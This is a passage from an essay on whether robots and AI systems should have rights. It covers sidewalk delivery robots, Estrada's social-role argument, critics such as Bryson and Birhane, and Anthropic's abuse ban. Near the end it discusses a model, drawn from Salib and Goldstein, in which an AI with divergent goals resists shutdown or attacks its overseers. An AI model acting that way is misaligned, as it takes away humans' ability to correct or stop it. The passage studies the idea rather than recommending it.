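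Cities elsewhere had more freedom to refuse delivery robots. The council in Glendale, California, voted 3–2 for a moratorium while it wrote rules, according to Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*. One member had seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking an accessible ramp, and another worried about delivery workers' livelihoods. Mayor Ara Najarian, who voted no, called the moratorium "a knee-jerk reaction" and said restaurants liked the robots. Serve said it was disappointed but understood the need for clear rules.

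In Chicago, about 100 robots were operating under a pilot program that will end in May 2027 unless the City Council extends it. Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026) reports that roughly 83% of respondents in a 1st Ward survey strongly disagreed with expanding the program. The ward's alderman, Daniel La Spata, then refused any expansion there but let the existing service continue. Disability advocates said the robots stopped in the middle of sidewalks, obstructed wheelchairs and walkers, and caused confusion at curb cuts. The companies said their robots replaced short car trips, reduced emissions and slowed down near people.

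By mid-April more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause Chicago's program, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Make Room for Robots*. Over a quarter of them also reported incidents, including collisions and injuries. In September, CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* described residents' frustration with robots crowding the sidewalks. In October the British campaign group Living Streets called for delivery robots to be banned from UK pavements, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026).

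The petition shows that the obstruction is real, but its signers are not a random sample. Neither the number of reports nor Serve's statement that it has completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries shows how often a delivery goes wrong. Someone applying Estrada's principle would want the number of collisions and blocked sidewalks per delivery for robots and for human couriers, including those on bicycles. That comparison would help a city judge the robots' safety, though the city could still decide that its sidewalks were too narrow for both.

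### Protecting robots from people

Estrada also supports legal protection for robots because crowds bully them. He cites two 2010 papers by Salvini and colleagues, one on the safety of service robots in cities, and a 2015 paper by Brscić and colleagues about helping social robots escape from abusive children. He gives no figures from them, so his paper doesn't show how common the abuse is. San Francisco evidently expected some, since its ordinance required companies to report public tampering with their robots. *Restaurant Business* notes that videos of robots stuck or tipped over are common on social media. Robots also cause damage, and the magazine mentions two in Chicago that broke the glass of bus shelters.

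Estrada thinks robots need protection from bullying whether or not they are persons. But the law already protects them as property, and kicking a delivery robot to pieces wrongs its owner, just as smashing a parked bicycle does. A robot's own right would add something only if the owner's right left a gap, for instance if the owner didn't mind the abuse. Estrada doesn't discuss such a case. The research on robots escaping from children takes the opposite approach to his, because it changes the robot's behavior instead of the children's.

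### Whose interests would the rights align?

Estrada concludes that extending rights to service robots is fair because it "encourages an alignment of interests between humans and machines". But he never says what interests a delivery robot has, and he doubts that it can suffer.

Estrada might mean the robot's goals, in the sense that a paperclip maximizer has a goal. A delivery robot's goal is to reach the customer, and a right to use the sidewalk wouldn't change it. The right might make conflict worse. Basu, Omotubora and Fox (2024), in *Autonomous delivery robots*, argue from game theory that a robot sharing space with pedestrians must be able to make credible threats of small harms. If people know it will always stop for them, they can always go first, and in a crowd it may never get through. They suggest treating robots as pedestrians under existing law and justifying the small harms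 by "robot self-defence" and the right to property. Florida and Virginia instead require the robot to wait.

Turing's request for contact gives Estrada a better argument. A robot that has to learn how people behave on sidewalks needs to spend time there, and a complete ban prevents this. But San Francisco issued permits that let up to nine robots get that experience without granting any of them a right, so a robot needs only permission to have this contact.

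The law can more plausibly align the company's interests with those of pedestrians. The company wants fast deliveries and pedestrians want a clear path, and a company that could lose its access has a reason to care about both. San Francisco could revoke a company's permit for breaking its conditions, and the company could then never get another. Florida passed its robot law in 2017, and in 2026 Coral Gables was still complaining that robots didn't yield, but it couldn't threaten to ban them. Coral Gables is only one city, and one of its commissioners said the robots had stopped to let him cross. Still, a guaranteed right to the sidewalk removes one of a city's best ways to make a company behave well.

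Estrada's claim would make more sense for a robot with interests of its own, because such a robot could benefit from the right and would have something to lose by abusing it.

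## Can a machine that feels nothing have rights?

Estrada's social role argument doesn't require a robot to have interests. He presented it in an online video in 2017, and Schwitzgebel set out its core on his blog. With the conclusion spelled out, it runs:

1. Some existing robots are social participants with a deep place in the social order.
2. Anything with such a place deserves respect and substantial protections, or "rights", whether or not it can feel joy or suffering.
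3. Some existing robots therefore deserve rights.

Most defenders of robot rights have in mind future machines with mental lives something like ours. Estrada instead compared robots to corpses and teddy bears. People treat a corpse with respect although it feels nothing, and they find it creepy when someone abuses a teddy bear. Schwitzgebel points out that neither reaction commits anyone to thinking the object has rights. Perhaps the dead person or her family has a claim on how others treat the body, and perhaps abusing the bear is disturbing because of what it reveals about the abuser. But one could also say that corpses and teddy bears have roles in social life, and that society has an interest in how people treat them.

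Schwitzgebel adds the case of hitchBOT, a robot that hitchhiked across Canada with the help of strangers. When its creators sent it to do the same in the United States, vandals in Philadelphia destroyed it. Its creators lost their property, and the people who had followed its journey and cheered it on also lost something.

Schwitzgebel accepts much of this. He agrees that wrecking a park or a historic building can harm a whole society, not just the owners. He also agrees that robots differ from buildings because they can act, at least in the sense that it is reasonable to treat them as having goals. Still, he is inclined to think that any rights today's robots deserve derive from people, as a flag's do. Human beings and apes matter apart from any role in our practices, and he thinks Estrada would need a further argument to show that simple robots do too.

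Estrada replied in the comments to a reader who had objected that a light timer can "act" too. He said that machines have different roles, so not all of them qualify. He would call a thermostat in a social setting a social agent, but he doubted that it does anything that calls for protection, whereas a delivery robot works among people in public. This distinction keeps the argument for protecting delivery robots from extending to every electronic circuit. It doesn't answer Schwitzgebel, who can agree that roles differ and still hold that all the protections exist for people's sake.

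The second premise should also cover only roles that are worth protecting. A dictator's statue in the main square, with a parade around it every year, has a deep place in social life, but people may be right to pull it down. The obvious way to judge whether a role is worth protecting is by what it does for people. With that restriction, Estrada's argument is very close to Schwitzgebel's position.

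Robots also don't need rights of their own to be protected from an owner who doesn't mind the abuse. Heritage laws can stop an owner from demolishing his historic house without giving the house a claim against him. A legislature could protect delivery robots from their owners in the same way.

### Other grounds for protecting a robot

If a company retires a delivery robot and tells some teenagers they may kick it to pieces, any objection has to rest on something other than the company's ownership of the robot.

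Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2015 that one being can deserve more moral consideration than another only if they differ in some relevant way. A machine with the same psychological and social characteristics as a person would deserve similar consideration, even if it were made of silicon. On this view, the teenagers don't wrong the robot, because it has nothing like those characteristics. A future robot that could suffer would deserve protection even if it was useless and everybody disliked it.

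Kate Darling, who studies how people respond to robots, adapts an argument that Kant made about animals. Kant thought that a man who is cruel to animals becomes hard in his dealings with people, and Darling suggests that cruelty to lifelike robots may do the same. If so, kicking the robot could harm the teenagers' characters and, later, other people. The case for protecting the robot then depends on whether kicking a wheeled box has this effect, and a robot with blinking eyes and a name might have a better claim to protection than a plain one. Darling also thinks laws follow public feeling more than biology. Estrada (2020), in *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*, cites her example of US laws that protect horses but not cows from slaughter for food.

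Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel start from social relations. According to Birhane and van Dijk's *Robot Rights?* (2020), Coeckelbergh holds that perceiving an artifact as an intelligent other is as valid as perceiving it as a mere machine. Gunkel questions the categories themselves. The MIT Press Reader's *2020* also questions them, calling the division of the world into persons and property "arguably arbitrary". Gunkel doesn't think Virginia's law settled the matter. In a passage Basbøll quotes, he says the legislators weren't trying to resolve the question of moral standing.

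It is hard to say what a relational view implies for the retired robot. A customer who greeted it every evening might object to its destruction, while a wheelchair user who kept meeting it at the curb might be glad to see it go. If neither of them misperceives the robot, someone still has to decide whose relationship with it counts.

Estrada's view is also relational, but it rests on the robot's role, which is more public than people's perceptions. Neighbors who feel differently about the robot can agree that it delivered dinners. Because his argument depends on that role, it may offer little to a retired robot, which no longer has the job.

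### Bryson on ownership and responsibility

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks that treating robots as persons has drawbacks that generous people overlook. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010), she explained that by "slaves" she meant "servants you own", and that having servants is good provided it dehumanizes nobody. She later apologized for the word, and according to Estrada she concluded that nobody can use it without invoking its human history.

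Bryson's argument in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* starts from the idea that people own robots. They design and build them and determine their goals, even if only by deciding how the robots will learn. A robot can't be frustrated unless someone gives it goals it can't meet, and it won't mind frustration unless someone programs it to. Bryson concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to", so builders should make robots that nobody owes anything to. In her view, they should back up each robot's memory elsewhere and mass-produce its body, so that no one hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building. A delivery robot is already close to this ideal, since the company can replace it with another.

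Bryson's second concern is misplaced empathy. People have limited time and attention for relationships, and she thinks radio, television and computer games already use up some of their drive to socialize. Time spent on a robot companion may leave less for friends and family. She allows exceptions, since isolated elderly people are healthier with a dog and some might benefit from a robot.

She also worries that companies and governments will use machines to evade responsibility. Her example is an unstaffed railway station where an early Sunday train fails to stop, and no one is there to apologize or send a taxi for passengers with flights to catch. The railway has saved on wages, and it now answers only for the service a machine can provide rather than what a person could. In a later version of the argument, published on Freedom to Tinker as *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*,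 Bryson says that people have full authorship of a robot's goals and would have to ignore or obscure this to hold the robot responsible.

Estrada answers the point about empathy well by arguing that caring about one thing doesn't always leave less care for others. Public art, for example, takes money that could go to people in need, but it may also make a society more cohesive. He also objects that Bryson cites no case of a company using a humanlike robot to escape liability, and that the law on corporate persons doesn't depend on anyone's empathy.

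The station example doesn't depend on empathy either, because a ticket machine can strand passengers who don't feel sorry for it. Bryson's point about responsibility therefore still holds, and it applies directly to a robot that blocks a ramp with no employee nearby. It is a reason to keep the company liable, but it doesn't conclusively rule out giving the robot some rights, since lawmakers can do both, as Virginia did.

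### The argument from human welfare

Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk object even to debating whether robots should have rights. In their view, a robot isn't the kind of thing that can be given or denied rights. They hold that being human means having lived, bodily experience within social practices, and that machines are part of that experience, as a cane extends a blind person's body. They agree with Bryson that human well-being comes first, but they reject her metaphor of robots as slaves, arguing that only a being that can be dehumanized can be a slave.

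They illustrate the point with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a man who was only acting. Some were traumatized, and one checked the death notices because he feared he had killed the man, but nobody had wronged the actor. Similarly, someone who treats a robot as a slave may damage himself, or perhaps society, but does not do the robot an injustice.

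Birhane and van Dijk then discuss Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user who described being "trapped" on the road in 2019 when a Starship delivery robot blocked her way onto the sidewalk. They think it is wrong in such a case to ask whether robots have a right to public space or whether a ban would infringe that right, and they compare doing so to "protecting the gun instead of the victim".

These are almost exactly Estrada's questions. He had raised them two years earlier at the same conference, but Birhane and van Dijk don't cite him. In May 2026, his university's record of his fair play paper showed only five citations in the Scopus database.

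The complaint about priorities is much older than either paper. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review, describes the reception of a 1988 essay on robot rights by Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah. Pakistani colleagues mocked Inayatullah for worrying about robots when they had only the right "to be brutalized by our leaders".

In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), Birhane, van Dijk and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale say that robot rights would resemble corporate rights, which they blame for weakening workers, consumers and voters. They call the idea a "smoke screen" that could shield the makers of harmful systems from legal accountability. In an earlier conference abstract, *Debunking Robot Rights* (van Dijk, Birhane and Pasquale, 2020), they also say that the image of an autonomous machine hides the exploited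 workers behind it. Estrada himself gives the example of Kiwibot, a delivery company in the San Francisco Bay Area that had operators in Colombia control its robots for less than $2 an hour.

The comparison with corporations suits sidewalk robots well, because a company would profit from its robot's right of way. The claim that machines can't have rights at all is harder to defend. It depends on a contested theory of what it is to be human, and lawmakers have already given rights to corporations, which have no bodies or experiences. The welfare argument doesn't depend on this claim, since Ackerman needs the ramp whatever a robot is. But her need only shows that she has priority over the robot on the ramp. A pedestrian also has to make way for a wheelchair, and he still has a right to use the sidewalk.

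### Does excluding robots endanger people?

Estrada answers Bryson at length in his 2020 paper. He calls her position "human supremacy", the view that public policy should systematically put human interests first, and chose the phrase to echo "white supremacy". He is concerned with the political classification of agents by type, and doesn't claim that robots suffer as oppressed people do.

Estrada argues that if a society protects humans from abuse by declaring that only robots may be abused, it will have to identify and classify people, "if only so they are not mistaken for robots". Whoever controls the classification can then turn it against people, as has often happened before. Estrada quotes the philosopher Charles Mills, who observed that most humans in history have not been socially recognized as persons.

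His best examples come from social media. Mexican activists used bots to get around state censorship and spread a report on human rights abuses. The armed forces might have called these bots malicious, though the human rights commission would have called them helpful. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected to laws requiring all bots to identify themselves, because the laws would also cover bots that people use for protected speech. People also try to discredit what others say online by calling them bots.

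A city can deny robots rights on a sidewalk without sorting humans into those who have rights and those who don't. It only has to define a delivery device, and nobody has to prove she is human to walk past one. The historical abuses came from excluding some human beings, so a rule that every human being has rights, whatever their abilities, guards against such abuses. Governments have often proclaimed universal rights and ignored them, as Estrada could answer, but recognizing robots wouldn't make those governments apply the rule to the people they left out.

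Estrada's argument is stronger online, where a website's operators can't see who is typing. Trying to keep bots out can harm people, because the operators may make everyone pass a test, and a person who fails loses access. But a site might still need the test to prevent fraud, even if some bots had rights.

In the Mexican case, the activists were the ones whose speech needed protection. Estrada also praises a community of Twitter bot makers for taking responsibility for what their bots say. One of the community's guidelines describes a bot as "an extension of its creator's will". Bryson had similarly suggested in 2010 that readers who disliked the servant metaphor could think of a robot as part of its owner's extended mind.

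Under Estrada's own theory, someone also has to distinguish delivery robots from thermostats. He would do this by role instead of type, which may be less dangerous but gives considerable power to whoever defines the roles.

### Rights as a reason to cooperate

A newer argument for AI rights also doesn't depend on machines having feelings, but its aim is to protect humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, all of which corporations already have.

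They start with a company whose AI has somewhat different goals from its own. The company will want to reprogram the AI or shut it down, and the AI will want to resist, because it can't achieve its goals if it is off. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below are invented, with the humans' payoff first and the AI's second.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
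|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 when they could have had 3. If the law enforces contracts between them, and trade adds 2 to each side's payoff as long as both keep the peace, then each gets 5 from peace and still only 4 from attacking a peaceful partner. Each still does better by attacking if the other attacks, so trade makes peace stable but doesn't guarantee it.

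A right not to be shut down works less well in this model. If it moves 1 unit of value from the humans to the AI, peace is worth 2 to the humans and 4 to the AI, so the humans have more to gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein argue more generally that such rights help one side about as much as they hurt the other, and they doubt that humans could credibly promise to keep honoring them. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the fear that any rights for AI would outlaw shutting it down. The law already balances rights against each other and protects their holders with fair procedures, and on this account it could allow an off-switch on the same terms.

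Salib and Goldstein agree with Estrada that a machine needn't be conscious to have rights, and that granting them could improve relations between humans and machines. But their argument covers only systems that have goals in conflict with ours, reason strategically and have at least moderate power. A delivery robot doesn't plan to avoid being switched off, and it has no use for money, so a contract or the threat of a fine wouldn't change what it does. These would affect the robot's operator, a company that can already make contracts, own property and sue.

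### Anthropic's ban on abusing its models

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic banned sustained and needless cruelty toward its Claude models. The ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose" (CBS News, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*). Ordinary frustration, criticism and testing don't count, and Anthropic enforces the ban mainly by letting Claude end the conversation (Sood, 2026, *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*). The ban took effect on November 12, after a backlash that was partly about whether to treat software like a person, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026).

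Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, as Business Standard reported that month. A ban makes sense under that uncertainty if it barely inconveniences users. Darling's argument could support the ban even if Claude feels nothing, and so could Estrada's, since Claude has a larger social role than any delivery robot. But the ban is a company's rule for its customers and gives Claude no legal right.

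Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks AI systems are not conscious and cannot suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This is a serious objection to some ways of training a model, but a weaker objection to a rule about how users behave. If Salib and Goldstein are right, a capable system with its own goals has a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody has mentioned its welfare.

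Bryson anticipated part of this dispute in 2010. She thought it might be sensible to program a robot to detect ill treatment, report it and perhaps avoid the abuser, but she saw no reason to make the robot suffer. A company could program a delivery robot to drive away from people who kick it, without teaching the robot anything about its own welfare.
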